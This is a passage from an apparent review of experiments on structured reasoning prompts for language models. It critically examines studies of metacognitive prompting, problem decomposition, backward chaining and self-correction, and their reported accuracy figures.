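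An experimenter who compared only the first and last rows would see success rise from 6 to 54 per cent and could easily credit the strategy. The effect of format is probably unusually large here, because the notation is unfamiliar and an invalid pattern counts as a failure, whereas a word problem needs only a number at the end. GPT-oss also reasons without being asked, and Liu, Sala and colleagues give this as the reason that asking produced no gain.

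A second control is to add text that should not help. *Right Tool, Right Job* (2026) reports that a very small language model seemed to gain 5 to 9 points on English tests when the prompt began with a list of French–English word pairs. Part of that gain came from a change in the answer template. With the template held constant, the relevant word pairs added 2.3 points and unrelated ones added 2.6. A model that small may react to prompts differently from larger ones, but the control would be easy to run on any prompt in this section. For example, nobody has compared the eight cognitive operations with eight irrelevant ones.

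### Planning, monitoring and evaluation

*Think²* (Elenjical, Kavuri and Varma, 2026) uses a prompt based on the psychologist Ann Brown's account of how people regulate their own thinking. In the planning phase, the model classifies the problem, outlines a strategy and predicts the form of the answer. In the monitoring phase, it carries out the plan and stops to check any step that seems complex. In the evaluation phase, it compares the result with its prediction and the problem's constraints.

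Unlike the earlier studies, this one includes a chain-of-thought condition. It tests Llama 3, which does not reason at length by default, and Qwen3, a reasoning model. Both models have about 8 billion parameters. The table shows accuracy in per cent, and "PME" means the three-phase prompt.

| Task | Llama plain | Llama chain-of-thought | Llama PME | Qwen plain | Qwen chain-of-thought | Qwen PME |
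|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grade-school mathematics (GSM8K) | 80.71 | 77.98 | 69.55 | 91.72 | 90.89 | 91.65 |
| Predicting a program's output (CRUXEval-O) | 5.25 | 25.62 | 5.12 | 55.50 | 55.75 | 55.88 |
| Writing short programs (MBPP) | 64.64 | 69.79 | 66.51 | 74.94 | 85.25 | 79.39 |
| Resisting common myths (TruthfulQA) | 49.57 | 49.82 | 51.16 | 49.94 | 50.06 | 50.67 |
| Reviewing an earlier answer (CorrectBench) | 52.91 | 75.02 | 68.14 | 79.03 | 82.15 | 82.56 |
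| Competition mathematics (AIME) | 1.29 | 1.07 | 1.29 | 4.82 | 4.93 | 5.89 |

The complete prompt had mixed results compared with the plain prompt. Llama's score fell 11 points on grade-school mathematics and rose 15 on reviewing earlier answers. Qwen's scores rose between 3 and 5 points on two tasks and changed by no more than about a point on the rest.

The three-phase prompt had less of an advantage over chain-of-thought than over a plain prompt. On four tasks, Llama scored 3 to 21 points lower with the three-phase prompt than with chain-of-thought, and it scored only marginally higher on the other two. Qwen gained less than one point on five tasks and lost almost six on writing programs. Asking the models to think step by step produced most of the improvement over a plain prompt that the three phases did.

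Elenjical and colleagues think the phases overload a model that has not been trained in long reasoning, so that following the format interferes with its mathematics. Llama's scores on grade-school mathematics are consistent with this. They fall steadily from the plain prompt to chain-of-thought, then to an older five-step "metacognitive" prompt (74.26 per cent), then to the three phases. The plain prompt may also have allowed some reasoning, because it required "only the final numeric answer" in the last line and left the model free to work through the problem above it.

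The wording of the three-phase prompt also changed from task to task. For reviewing earlier answers, it included an instruction to keep the previous answer unless another option was clearly better. This should reduce the number of right answers that the model changes to wrong ones when checking its work. The chain-of-thought prompt contained no guidance on when to change an answer.

Another problem is the limit of 2,048 tokens on each response. In *The Coupling Tax* (2026), the same Qwen model was tested on GSM8K with a limit of 256 tokens. It scored 18.0 per cent with its reasoning mode on and 87.5 per cent with it off, because 98.6 per cent of the reasoning responses reached the limit. The two modes scored the same only when the limit was raised to 2,048 tokens. That is enough for grade-school problems, but competition problems need much longer solutions. Qwen's scores of 5 to 6 per cent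 on AIME probably reflect responses that were cut off, which makes the one-point advantage of the three phases hard to interpret.

Elenjical and colleagues also had the model first classify each question as needing either the three phases or a direct answer. This raised Qwen's score on predicting program output from 55.88 to 57.88 per cent, but lowered Llama's score on reviewing answers from 68.14 to 57.34 per cent. They suspect that the model estimated difficulty from surface features and answered short but tricky questions directly.

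### What the raters preferred

In the same study, people compared 580 pairs of Qwen's reasoning traces, one from the three-phase prompt and one from another prompt. Excluding ties, they judged the three-phase trace more trustworthy in 84.1 per cent of pairs and more self-aware in 84.2 per cent. When the other prompt was chain-of-thought, the figures were 82.0 and 83.3 per cent.

These margins are far larger than Qwen's accuracy gains on GSM8K and CorrectBench, the two tasks that supplied the pairs. The three-phase prompt beat chain-of-thought by less than a point on both. The raters did not know which prompt had produced which trace, but a trace divided into planning, monitoring and evaluation is easy to recognise. "Self-awareness" also meant explicit self-monitoring, which the prompt includes instructions to write. The raters were volunteers from the researchers' own institute, and each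 judged ten samples. Elenjical and colleagues don't say how many comparisons ended in ties.

The study also reports a "threefold increase" in self-correction, from 16 to 50 per cent. The model improved 12 of the 24 three-phase traces that contained an initial error, compared with 7 of the 43 traces with an error from all other prompts.

Part of the contrast comes from the weakest comparison, the standard prompt, which recovered from only 1 of 20 errors. Chain-of-thought recovered from 3 of 12. The three-phase prompt recovered from 12 of 24, but Fisher's exact test, which suits small counts, gives a p-value of about 0.28 for its difference from chain-of-thought, so chance could easily explain that difference. The overall error rate was also lower with the three phases (4.1 against 7.4 per cent), but the difference from chain-of-thought alone was again not statistically significant. The reported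 human comparison does not include the older metacognitive prompt, which is the closest rival.

### Reasoning styles and model size

Llama's losses and Qwen's small gains suggest that the effect of a structured prompt depends on the model. Two models are too few to confirm this, since they differ in training and in other ways. *StyleBench* (Guo, Gu and colleagues, 2025) tested five styles of prompt on five tasks, using 15 open models with 270 million to 120 billion parameters. It included no plain prompt, so its results can rank the styles against each other but can't show whether any of them works better than asking the question alone.

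Two of the styles are named after search methods, but in this study both are single prompts. "Tree-of-Thought" asks the model to imagine three experts discussing the problem, which is very different from the search program of the same name described earlier. The printed prompt for "Algorithm-of-Thought" asks for forward reasoning and then a check that works backwards from the answer, although the method is supposed to involve trying paths and backtracking.

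Both styles paid off only for large models (over 15 billion parameters), and mainly on competition mathematics and the Game of 24. Small and medium models did no better with them than with simpler styles. Chain-of-thought was best on grade-school mathematics at every size. One medium model, Qwen 7B, shows the pattern in detail:

| Style | What the prompt asks for | GSM8K (%) | Logic questions (%) | Game of 24 (%) | Average of five tasks (%) |
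|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain-of-Thought | Every step in full | 92.4 | 40.0 | 17.6 | 50.2 |
| Chain-of-Draft | A short draft, then refinement | 92.8 | 47.8 | 22.8 | 54.0 |
| Sketch-of-Thought | Compact symbols and equations | 89.8 | 51.8 | 24.4 | 52.5 |
| Tree-of-Thought | Three experts in discussion | 91.6 | 32.8 | 16.4 | 47.8 |
| Algorithm-of-Thought | Forward reasoning, then a backward check | 92.0 | 29.4 | 15.4 | 48.0 |

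The styles hardly differ on grade-school mathematics. On the Game of 24, where search ought to help most, the two search-like styles came last.

Guo and colleagues conclude that small and medium models lack the capacity to reason reliably, and that more structure can't make up for this. Their examples fit that conclusion, since smaller models often settled on a wrong answer well before the token limit. Llama 8B, asked to make 24 from 3, 3, 12 and 12, answered 12 + 12, which leaves out both 3s.

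But the experiment also favoured short answers. Responses to the grade-school, logic and commonsense questions were limited to 512 tokens, which puts any style that asks for a discussion or a second pass at a disadvantage. The two concise styles also had the advantage of solved examples in their prompts (more than 20 for Chain-of-Draft), which demonstrated the answer format as well. The printed prompts for the other three styles contain no examples.

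Some of the failures look like problems with answer format. On five-option commonsense questions, medium models averaged only about 6 per cent with the best prompt style, while random guessing would give 20. The prompt asked for a "final numerical answer" although the options were letters, which probably lowered the scores. In the detailed results, however, Qwen 7B scored at least 73 per cent on the same task, which would put the average of the four medium models above 18 even if the other three scored zero. The averages and the detailed results must therefore differ in model version, prompt or scoring.

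An appendix on the Game of 24 contains a similar error. For the numbers 2, 2, 7 and 10, it marks five responses of "no solution" as correct, although another response in the same table gives a valid solution, (10 ÷ 2 + 7) × 2. The broad finding that elaborate prompts suit larger models agrees with Llama's results in the three-phase study and may well be right, but the exact percentages are less reliable.

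### Comparisons at equal token budgets

The studies described so far all let the longer prompt produce longer output, within any limit that applied. More recent work tries to hold the budget constant. In *Thinking Costs Tokens*, Nolasque, Grey and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5.4 mini 1,000 questions about financial reports under 14 budgets. One system retrieved passages from the report and answered in a single call. The other first planned its searches, then wrote one or more candidate answers, had a program check each one and, if the budget allowed, repaired those that failed.

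The budget covered both the prompt and the output, with each input token counting as 0.17 of an output token to reflect its lower price. At 1,000 tokens, the single call got 18 per cent of questions right and the planning system 0.1 per cent, because the plan used up the tokens needed for an answer. At 1,500 tokens, the planning system got 24 per cent right and the single call 20.6 per cent. At 42,000 tokens, they got about 44 and 40 per cent.

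At 1,500 tokens the planning system had room for only one candidate and no repairs, so its lead there must come mostly from better searches. The lead stayed between 3 and 5 points as the token limit rose, although the system could then try up to nine candidates and five repairs. Checking and repairing therefore seem to have added little to the gain from planning.

Equal budgets also did not mean equal use, because the single call could write at most 256 tokens, however large its budget, and could use the rest only to read more of the report. A fairer baseline would have used the budget to generate several independent answers and vote among them. The checker was also a program, not the model reviewing its own work.

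Asking for a particular length in the prompt is a poor substitute for a budget because, as Wang and Reid point out, it changes what kind of reasoning the model writes as well as how much. Replacing part of the text with meaningless symbols avoids this problem. *Structured Thoughts For Improved Reasoning And Context Pruning* (2026) used that method in an experiment that trained a model on traces divided into attempts and summaries of their outcomes. Training on these traces raised average performance by 3.66 per cent over ordinary ones. When mask symbols of the same length replaced every summary, the gain was 1.69 per cent. A little under half of the benefit therefore remained without the content of the summaries, though the traces still included the attempts.

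Even when lengths are matched, certain words may improve accuracy by starting the model off in a style of writing that tends to end in correct answers. *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (2026) tested this on Olmo-3-7B by beginning its response with a line break and the word "okay". The opening raised accuracy and lengthened the average response from 4,800 to 6,700 tokens. It still helped when both sets of responses were cut to the same number of tokens, from 1,000 upwards, so length doesn't fully explain the gain. Other openings produced responses about twice as long again but scored lower than no opening.

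The word "Okay" doesn't mention subgoals, checking or backtracking. If it can still improve accuracy at a fixed length, then a cognitive-behaviour prompt that does the same may work by triggering a style of reasoning, regardless of which behaviours it lists. To test this, researchers would need to compare that prompt with one of similar length and tone that leaves out the behaviours.

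## Experiments on splitting a problem and working back from the goal

A prompt that names eight operations can help or hurt for many reasons, so experiments on one behaviour at a time should be easier to interpret. Researchers have studied subgoal decomposition on its own since 2022, and two early prompts still serve as baselines.

### Least-to-most prompting

In *Least-to-Most Prompting Enables Complex Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Zhou, Schärli and colleagues (2022) prompted models in two stages. The model first sees examples of problems split into easier ones and splits a new problem the same way. It then solves the pieces in order, and each new prompt includes the answers so far. To join the last letters of "think, machine, learning", for example, it works out "ke" for the first two words and then adds the "g" of "learning".

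The main result comes from SCAN, a test in which a model translates commands such as "look thrice after jump" into sequences of actions. On commands that require long sequences, a version of GPT-3 scored 99.7 per cent with least-to-most prompting and 16.2 per cent with chain-of-thought prompting. Both methods used the same worked translations, but least-to-most also had eight examples of how to split a command.

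Unlike word problems, SCAN commands can be split almost mechanically. On the GSM8K word problems, splitting raised the score only from 60.87 to 62.39 per cent, or about 20 more correct answers out of 1,319. It helped more on problems that need at least five steps, where the score rose from 39.07 to 45.23 per cent, but made results slightly worse on two-step problems. The GSM8K version put the splitting and the solving into one prompt, so it is closer to a cognitive-behaviour prompt than the SCAN version was.

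The model could solve nearly all the GSM8K problems it had missed once a person split them into subproblems. This didn't surprise Zhou, Schärli and colleagues, since finding the right split is most of the work of solving a problem. They also found that examples of splitting math word problems did not teach the model to split commonsense questions.

*Rethinking the Role of Prompting Strategies in LLM Test-Time Scaling* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared least-to-most with chain-of-thought when the final answer is chosen by a vote over several of the model's answers. It tested six models on six benchmarks and calculated the accuracy each prompt would approach with unlimited votes. Chain-of-thought beat least-to-most on all six models, but only by 0.1 to 1.0 points.

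They give an example of how voting can reverse a ranking. Suppose least-to-most gives the right answer 40 per cent of the time and one particular wrong answer 50 per cent of the time. Chain-of-thought is right 30 per cent of the time, but no single wrong answer exceeds 20 per cent. Least-to-most is better on a single run, but with enough votes it will almost always be wrong and chain-of-thought almost always right. An earlier comparison, *Reasoning in Token Economies* (2024), had more mixed results. Voting over ordinary chain-of-thought was very competitive, but other prompts ended with higher scores for some models and datasets.

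### Plan-and-solve prompting

In *Plan-and-Solve Prompting*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2023) gave the model an instruction without examples. Instead of "Let's think step by step", their prompt begins "Let's first understand the problem and devise a plan to solve the problem", then asks the model to carry out the plan step by step. A second prompt extracts the final answer. A longer version of the first prompt also asks the model to list the variables and their values and to calculate intermediate results carefully.

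Averaged over six sets of mathematics problems, GPT-3 scored 70.4 per cent with chain-of-thought, 72.9 with the planning instruction and 76.7 with the longer version. The planning instruction alone therefore accounts for 2.5 of the 6.3 points gained. Some of the rest may come from trying several wordings. On AQuA, a set of 254 algebra questions, three very similar wordings of the longer prompt scored 42.9, 43.7 and 46.0 per cent, and the main comparison uses the best of them. All three beat chain-of-thought, which scored 38.9.

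In a sample of 100 GSM8K problems, the longer prompt reduced missing-step errors from 12 to 7, but misunderstandings of the question stayed at 27. This is consistent with the idea that a plan helps a model keep track of its steps but not interpret the question correctly.

The advantage has since disappeared on models that reason without being prompted to. Struppek, Hintersdorf and colleagues (2025), in *Focused Chain-of-Thought*, found no noticeable difference in accuracy or output length between plan-and-solve and chain-of-thought prompts on Qwen3 reasoning models. They measured accuracy as pass@5 (at least one right answer in five attempts), which could hide a small difference in single-run accuracy.

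*ReasonLab* (2026) reports a similar result on multiple-choice questions. Five techniques, including plan-and-solve and chain-of-thought, beat a direct prompt by 3.9 to 4.7 points, and none was clearly better than the others. The gain disappeared on models that already reason by default. The most likely explanation is that all five techniques help by getting a model to write some reasoning before it answers, and that the exact instruction matters little.

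### When the plan is already correct

A planning prompt tests both whether a model can make a good plan and whether it can carry it out. In *Decomposed Prompting Does Not Fix Knowledge Gaps, But Helps Models Say "I Don't Know"*, Madhwal, Zhang and colleagues (2026) supplied the plans so that they could test only how well models carried them out.

They used factual questions that require several linked facts, and the models had to answer from memory. One question asks which founding member of the European Union has the northernmost capital city. Its plan has three sub-questions: which countries were the founding members, what their capitals are, and which capital is furthest north. The study compared three conditions:

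| Condition | What the model receives | How it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | The question | One call, final answer only |
| Assistive | The full plan and a few worked examples | One call, with an answer to every sub-question |
| Incremental | One sub-question at a time, with earlier answers filled in | One call per sub-question, then a call to combine the answers |

In the incremental condition, the model doesn't see the original question until the last call.

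A language model drafted the plans, using step-by-step annotations where a dataset had them. The researchers checked every plan by hand, so that a wrong answer would be due to missing knowledge or poor execution, not a bad plan. After they removed ambiguous and time-dependent questions, 1,433 remained from six datasets: Bamboogle, CRAG, FRAMES, HotpotQA, Mintaka and MuSiQue. Gemini 2.5 Flash, one of the nine models in the study, judged whether the answers were correct.

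The table averages each model's results over the six datasets, giving each dataset equal weight.

| Model | Direct accuracy (%) | Change with assistive (points) | Change with incremental (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 21.7 | +10.1 | +5.5 |
| Qwen3 8B | 16.9 | +9.9 | +7.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 20.9 | +10.7 | +14.1 |
| Qwen3 32B | 24.3 | +11.9 | +9.3 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 32.1 | +11.0 | +12.1 |
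| Llama 3.3 70B | 40.2 | +11.5 | +11.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 64.9 | −2.9 | −3.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 70.5 | +0.6 | −3.1 |
| GPT-5.1 | 72.6 | +0.3 | −3.7 |

The six open models gained about 10 to 12 points in accuracy when given the plan, while the three strongest models gained almost nothing or lost accuracy. Gains also varied by dataset. Qwen2.5 72B's accuracy rose from 31.7 to 58.5 per cent on Bamboogle but only from 34.9 to 36.1 per cent on HotpotQA.

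Madhwal and colleagues suggest that the strongest models have already internalised the reasoning that a plan provides, but the study's design allows a simpler explanation. The direct prompt told models to give only a one-line answer without showing their reasoning, and the study had no chain-of-thought condition. GPT-5.1, however, ran with its built-in reasoning on, so it could work through the steps before answering under any prompt. Part of the weaker models' gain may therefore come simply from writing out intermediate facts, as in *ReasonLab*, and part from the assistive prompt's worked examples.

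Another possible cause of the losses in the incremental condition is that a sub-question can be ambiguous on its own even when the full question is not, and an early mistake passes into every later call.

The result is also weaker evidence about ordinary prompts because the plans were checked by hand. A user who writes "split this into subgoals" supplies no verified plan and leaves the planning to the model. In a separate audit, Madhwal and colleagues had Qwen2.5 72B write 120 plans and judged 103 of them (86 per cent) valid. Given the sample size, the true rate could plausibly be from 78 to 91 per cent.

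The audit did not measure how accurate answers would be with these plans, but it can be roughly estimated. Qwen2.5 72B averaged 43.1 per cent with checked plans. If 14 per cent of the plans were invalid, always led to wrong answers and were spread evenly across easy and hard questions, its average would drop to 37.0 per cent and its gain over the direct prompt would shrink from 11 points to about 5. The real average could be higher, since a model can sometimes reach the right answer despite a flawed plan, but weaker models would probably write worse plans.

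### Disagreement as a warning

A plan that doesn't improve the answer can still show when the answer is doubtful. Madhwal and colleagues compared each direct answer with the answer reached through the plan, and had the model say "I don't know" if the two differed. The reasoning is that the model should give the same answer both ways if it knows the fact, but may not if it is guessing.

GPT-5.1 got 19 of the 123 Bamboogle questions wrong in the direct condition. Comparing its direct and assistive answers caught 12 of these errors (63 per cent) but also rejected 2 right answers, so 86 per cent of the rejected answers were wrong. Accuracy would be about 94 per cent on the remaining questions, compared with 85 per cent on all 123.

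Another statistic in the paper, the "reliability multiplier", implies that the rule would reject five right answers instead of two. The multiplier is the number of right direct answers that agree with the decomposed answer, divided by the number of right direct answers that don't. It is about 20 in this case.

The multiplier can also make the signal look stronger than it is. It reaches 50 for Gemini 2.5 Pro on Mintaka, but the two answers agreed on 93 per cent of those questions, so it would be about 14 even if agreement had nothing to do with being right.

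The study's main score, F1, combines the share of errors caught with the share of rejections that are justified. It is hard to interpret for weak models. Qwen3 8B scored 0.93 on Bamboogle with the disagreement rule, but it answered only 12 per cent of the questions correctly, so rejecting every answer would have scored about the same.

A fairer measure is AUROC, the chance that a method rates a randomly chosen wrong answer as more doubtful than a randomly chosen right one, with ties counted as half. Guessing scores 0.5. The disagreement rule scored 0.82 for Qwen3 8B on Bamboogle and 0.81 for GPT-5.1, so it tells wrong answers from right ones better than guessing for both models. Asking GPT-5.1 "Are you sure?" scored 0.66.

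Disagreement can't reveal an error that appears in both the direct answer and the plan's answer. On CRAG, the disagreement rule caught only 40 per cent of GPT-5.1's errors, and asking the model whether it was sure worked better. Disagreement also doesn't show which answer to trust. For GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, both answers were wrong in about 67 per cent of disagreements, and in the rest the direct answer and the plan's answer were right almost equally often. Asking for a fact in a separate sub-question doesn't help if the model doesn't know that fact.

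The second answer may not have to come from a decomposition. The researchers also sampled seven direct answers per question and used the size of the largest agreeing group as a measure of confidence. Averaged over three datasets, disagreement between prompts gave a higher AUROC than repeated sampling for Qwen3 8B, Qwen3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. Repeated sampling did slightly better for Gemini 2.5 Pro, the strongest of the four models (0.76 against 0.73). Both methods used roughly six times the tokens of a direct answer.

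### Proving a statement backwards

*LAMBADA* (Kazemi, Kim and colleagues, 2022) was an influential early test of backward chaining, which can reduce the number of paths to consider. Its program decides whether a set of facts and rules proves a statement, disproves it or leaves it open. The program runs the search and calls a language model for each small judgement.

In an invented example, the facts are "Ann is tall" and "Ann is quiet". The rules are "Quiet people are kind" and "Tall, kind people are not loud". The goal is to decide whether Ann is loud.

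| Operation | Result |
|---|---|
| Check the facts against the goal | No fact settles whether Ann is loud |
| Select a rule whose conclusion concerns the goal | "Tall, kind people are not loud" |
| Split the goal using the rule's conditions | Prove that Ann is tall and that Ann is kind |
| Prove "Ann is tall" | A fact proves it |
| Prove "Ann is kind" | The other rule requires that Ann is quiet, and a fact proves that |
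| Compare the rule's conclusion with the goal | They are opposites, so the goal is disproved |

If a subgoal fails, the program tries another applicable rule. It returns "unknown" when it runs out of rules or reaches a depth limit.

With Google's PaLM model, LAMBADA was 44 per cent more accurate, in relative terms, than chain-of-thought on the hardest ProofWriter problems, which need up to five steps and include goals that the facts neither prove nor disprove. When Kazemi and colleagues removed those goals, chain-of-thought was competitive with LAMBADA. But they examined 50 of chain-of-thought's correct answers by hand and found a correct proof in only 28 per cent. The most common fault was an invented fact or rule.

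The LAMBADA paper also tested whether a single prompt could achieve the same results, by showing the model examples of proofs written from the goal back to the facts. The model's answers were about as accurate as when the examples were ordinary forward proofs, but its proofs were substantially worse. For that generation of models, LAMBADA's advantage depended on the program and its separate calls, and prompting the model to reason backwards did not reproduce it.

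### When subgoals interfere

LAMBADA can prove subgoals one at a time because proving one statement never makes another false. An action, however, can undo a subgoal that has already been achieved. In a classic example from planning research, block C sits on block A, and block B stands alone on the table. The goal is a tower with A on B and B on C, and only a block with nothing on top of it can move.

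| Approach | What happens |
|---|---|
| Put A on B first | C goes to the table and A goes on B. B now has to move onto C, but A must come off first, which undoes the first subgoal. |
| Put B on C first | B goes on C, which is still on A. A now has to move, but B and C must come off first, which undoes the first subgoal. |
| Plan for both together | C goes to the table, B goes on C, and A goes on B. |

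Both subgoals are correct, and the solver would find the conflict by checking both at the end. After the first approach, it could put B on C and then put A back on B, finishing in five moves instead of three. The instruction "solve the subgoals in order" alone doesn't include that final check.

The weakness lies in treating the subgoals as separate, and it doesn't mean models can't plan. Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025), in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, report that Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245 of 360 newly created planning tasks, compared with 234 for the best conventional planning program.

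### Working back from a diagnosis

Medicine offers a looser kind of backward reasoning, from a suspected disease to the signs it should produce. Zhou, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable differential diagnosis with dual-inference large language models*, built a system called Dual-Inf around this idea. A differential diagnosis is a list of conditions that could explain a patient's symptoms, and Dual-Inf produces one in four steps:

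1. A forward call reads the patient's notes and proposes diagnoses, with reasons for each.
2. A backward call receives the diagnoses and recalls the symptoms and test results that usually go with them.
3. An examining call compares the recalled signs with the notes, removes faulty reasons and adds missing ones.
4. If fewer than three reasons support a diagnosis, the system reports it to the forward call as doubtful and starts again, for up to five rounds.

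The researchers collected 570 notes from published medical exercises in nine specialties, and physicians wrote the reference diagnoses and explanations. They compared Dual-Inf with chain-of-thought, a version of chain-of-thought designed for diagnosis, a method that contrasts several solutions, and voting over five chains of thought. With GPT-4, Dual-Inf scored 0.533 on diagnoses, compared with 0.472 for voting, the strongest baseline in the reported comparisons. Explanations improved more, from 0.334 to 0.446. With GPT-4o and two Llama-based models, Dual-Inf also gave better diagnoses than voting.

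In the preprint, *Interpretable Differential Diagnosis with Dual-Inference Large Language Models* (2024), they report what happened when they removed components:

| Components (GPT-4) | Diagnosis accuracy | Explanation accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Forward only | 0.443 | 0.294 |
| Forward and examination | 0.449 | 0.302 |
| Forward, backward and examination | 0.453 | 0.358 |
| Forward, examination and repeated rounds | 0.497 | 0.373 |
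| All components | 0.533 | 0.446 |

Backward inference on its own hardly changed the diagnoses, adding 0.004, which is within the variation between runs. With repeated rounds, it added 0.036. Repeated rounds added 0.048 even without backward inference, so most of the improvement came from trying again. Removing backward inference from another diagnosis system, *MSDiagnosis* (2024), had a similarly modest effect, lowering its F1 score for the final diagnosis by 2.28 points.

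Backward inference improved explanations by 0.073 with the extra rounds and by 0.056 without them. This makes sense, because the examining call can add recalled symptoms directly to the explanation when they match the notes. Clinicians who rated explanations for 100 notes also preferred Dual-Inf to voting. They gave 25 of its explanations a 4 out of 5 for usefulness, compared with 10 from voting.

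The design favours Dual-Inf in two ways. Dual-Inf can make up to 15 calls per patient, three in each round, while the voting baseline draws only five chains. The researchers also counted types of error on 100 cases chosen because voting had explained them wrongly, which makes almost any other method look better than voting. The backward step also has a weakness. The same model proposes the diagnosis and recalls the symptoms, so an error about a disease can affect both.

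### Better answers or better warnings

The evidence suggests that splitting a problem into parts improves accuracy mainly when the model would otherwise answer without written reasoning, and when the split is easy to find or someone has already checked it. Most reasoning models write out their reasoning anyway, and in most real tasks the split is neither easy to find nor already checked. Working back from the goal (backward chaining) improved accuracy as part of a program that could search or try again, but there is only weak evidence that a single instruction to work backwards does.

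Decomposition also helps with deciding when to abstain, even for models whose accuracy it no longer improves. But a decomposition prompt alone gives the user one answer and nothing to compare it to. The user gets the abstention benefit only by also asking the question directly and treating a mismatch between the answers as a reason to doubt both.

LAMBADA abstains more explicitly by answering "unknown", but this too depends on the program, and a search can fail because the model overlooked a rule. Dual-Inf's count of supporting reasons might also help a doctor decide which diagnoses to doubt. The study used the count to trigger another attempt and did not report whether diagnoses with more support were more often right.

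## Experiments on checking and backtracking

Checking and backtracking happen after a model has written something that might be wrong, whereas splitting a problem into subgoals changes how it reaches its first answer. Experiments can therefore count how many errors the model fixes and how many correct answers it makes wrong. These counts depend heavily on whether the model checks its own work or a program that has the task's rules checks it.

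### Self-correction without feedback

*Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) reported the best-known early test. The model answered a question, reviewed its answer in a second call, and then answered again with the review in its prompt. Nobody told it whether its first answer was right. Some earlier studies had reported large gains from this procedure, but they used the correct answers ("labels") to decide when to stop revising, so the model could not change a right answer to a wrong one.

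| Model and task (accuracy, %) | First answer | After one review | After two reviews | With labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, word problems | 75.9 | 75.1 | 74.7 | 84.3 |
| GPT-3.5, commonsense questions | 75.8 | 38.1 | 41.8 | 89.7 |
| GPT-4, word problems | 95.5 | 91.5 | 89.0 | 97.5 |
| GPT-4, commonsense questions | 82.0 | 79.5 | 80.0 | 85.5 |
| Llama 2 70B, word problems | 62.0 | 43.5 | 36.5 | not tested |

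Even the gains with labels show little skill at finding errors. The commonsense questions have five options, so someone who learns that an answer is wrong and guesses among the other four will find the right one within two tries half the time. Such guessing would raise GPT-3.5's accuracy from 75.8 to 87.9 per cent and GPT-4's from 82 to 91 per cent, higher than GPT-4 actually scored.

On the word problems, GPT-3.5 kept its first answer 74.7 per cent of the time. When it changed an answer, it went from right to wrong slightly more often than from wrong to right, for a net loss of about 16 correct answers across the 1,319 problems. It changed many more answers on the commonsense questions. Huang and colleagues suggest that the wrong options in those questions often look relevant, so asking the model to review its answer can push it towards one of them.

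The wording of the request also mattered. Huang and colleagues told GPT-3.5 to "Review your previous answer and find problems with your answer", which implies that the answer has problems. They gave GPT-4 Turbo a more neutral request, "Verify whether your answer is correct, and provide an explanation", and its score fell by only one word problem out of 200. But none of the wordings they tried raised accuracy.

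False alarms are still common in more recent work. In *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026), models that reviewed their own output reported 374 real errors and 1,106 false ones. Reviews by a different model reported 771 real errors and 1,988 false ones. In both cases, roughly three-quarters of the reported errors were false.

Huang and colleagues also show how a study can make self-correction look better than it is. One way is to ignore the extra model calls it uses, which could instead produce fresh attempts. In a related method, copies of GPT-3.5 debated each other's answers and scored 83.0 per cent on the word problems with nine responses, while a vote over nine independent answers scored 88.2 per cent.

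A poor first prompt can also make review look more useful than it is. In one task, GPT-3.5 had to write a text using 20 to 30 given concepts, and reviewing its work raised the share it included from 53.0 to 61.1 per cent. The first prompt did not clearly require all the concepts. When Huang and colleagues added that instruction, the first attempt included 81.8 per cent and review lowered this to 75.1 per cent.

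### GPT-4 as its own verifier

Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2025), in *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models*, chose tasks in which a program can check any answer exactly:

- The Game of 24, using 100 hard puzzles.
- Graph colouring, in which the model gives each point in a network one of a few colours so that no two linked points match.
- Blocksworld, which asks for a sequence of moves that rearranges stacks of blocks.
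- Mystery Blocksworld, which has the same structure but disguises the names of the objects and actions.

GPT-4 proposed an answer, and a separate call to GPT-4 judged it. If the judge rejected the answer, GPT-4 received the criticism and the full history and tried again, for up to 15 rounds. In other conditions, a sound verifier replaced the judge. The table shows how many of 100 problems each setup solved.

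| Set-up | Game of 24 | Graph colouring | Blocksworld | Mystery Blocksworld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 5 | 16 | 40 | 4 |
| GPT-4 checks itself | 3 | 2 | 55 | 0 |
| Sound verifier, reports only that an answer is wrong | 36 | 38 | 60 | 10 |
| Sound verifier, reports the first error | 38 | 37 | 87 | 8 |
| Sound verifier, up to 15 fresh attempts | 28 | 40 | 68 | 9 |
| Sound verifier, up to 25 fresh attempts | 42 | 44 | 72 | 14 |
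| Most common of 15 answers, no verifier | 6 | 14 | 42 | 4 |

Self-checking helped only in Blocksworld, while the sound verifier helped in every task. In the "fresh attempts" rows, the model received the same prompt each time and saw no criticism or earlier answers. In the Game of 24, fifteen such attempts gained 23 points, compared with 33 with first-error feedback. In graph colouring, they gained as much as first-error feedback did. Most of the benefit therefore came from having many guesses and a program that could identify a correct one. Voting over 15 answers hardly helped, because correct answers were too rare to win.

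In Blocksworld, reporting the first error raised the score from 60 to 87, far more than chance would explain. This doesn't fit Stechly and colleagues' conclusion that the amount of feedback made very little difference. So criticism can help, but here it came from a program that knew the rules.

### What the error rates imply

The researchers also measured how often GPT-4's check was wrong, mostly on answers that they had constructed for the purpose.

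| Error rate of GPT-4's check (%) | Game of 24 | Graph colouring | Blocksworld | Mystery Blocksworld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers accepted (false positives) | 10.4 | 6.5 | 18.6 | 0.5 |
| Right answers rejected (false negatives) | 20.7 | 95.8 | 15.5 | 97.1 |

In the check-and-revise formula, f is the false-negative rate and d is 100 per cent minus the false-positive rate. Treating the whole loop as one check then gives a rough idea of how often the model repaired an error it had caught (r) and how often a false alarm spoiled an answer (b), neither of which the researchers measured.

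In graph colouring, GPT-4 first solved 16 of 100 problems. Its check would reject about 15 of those 16 right answers and about 79 of the 84 wrong ones. Only 2 answers were right at the end. For the formula to give that result, GPT-4 must have turned at least 90 per cent of the rejected right answers into wrong ones and corrected fewer than 2 per cent of the rejected wrong answers.

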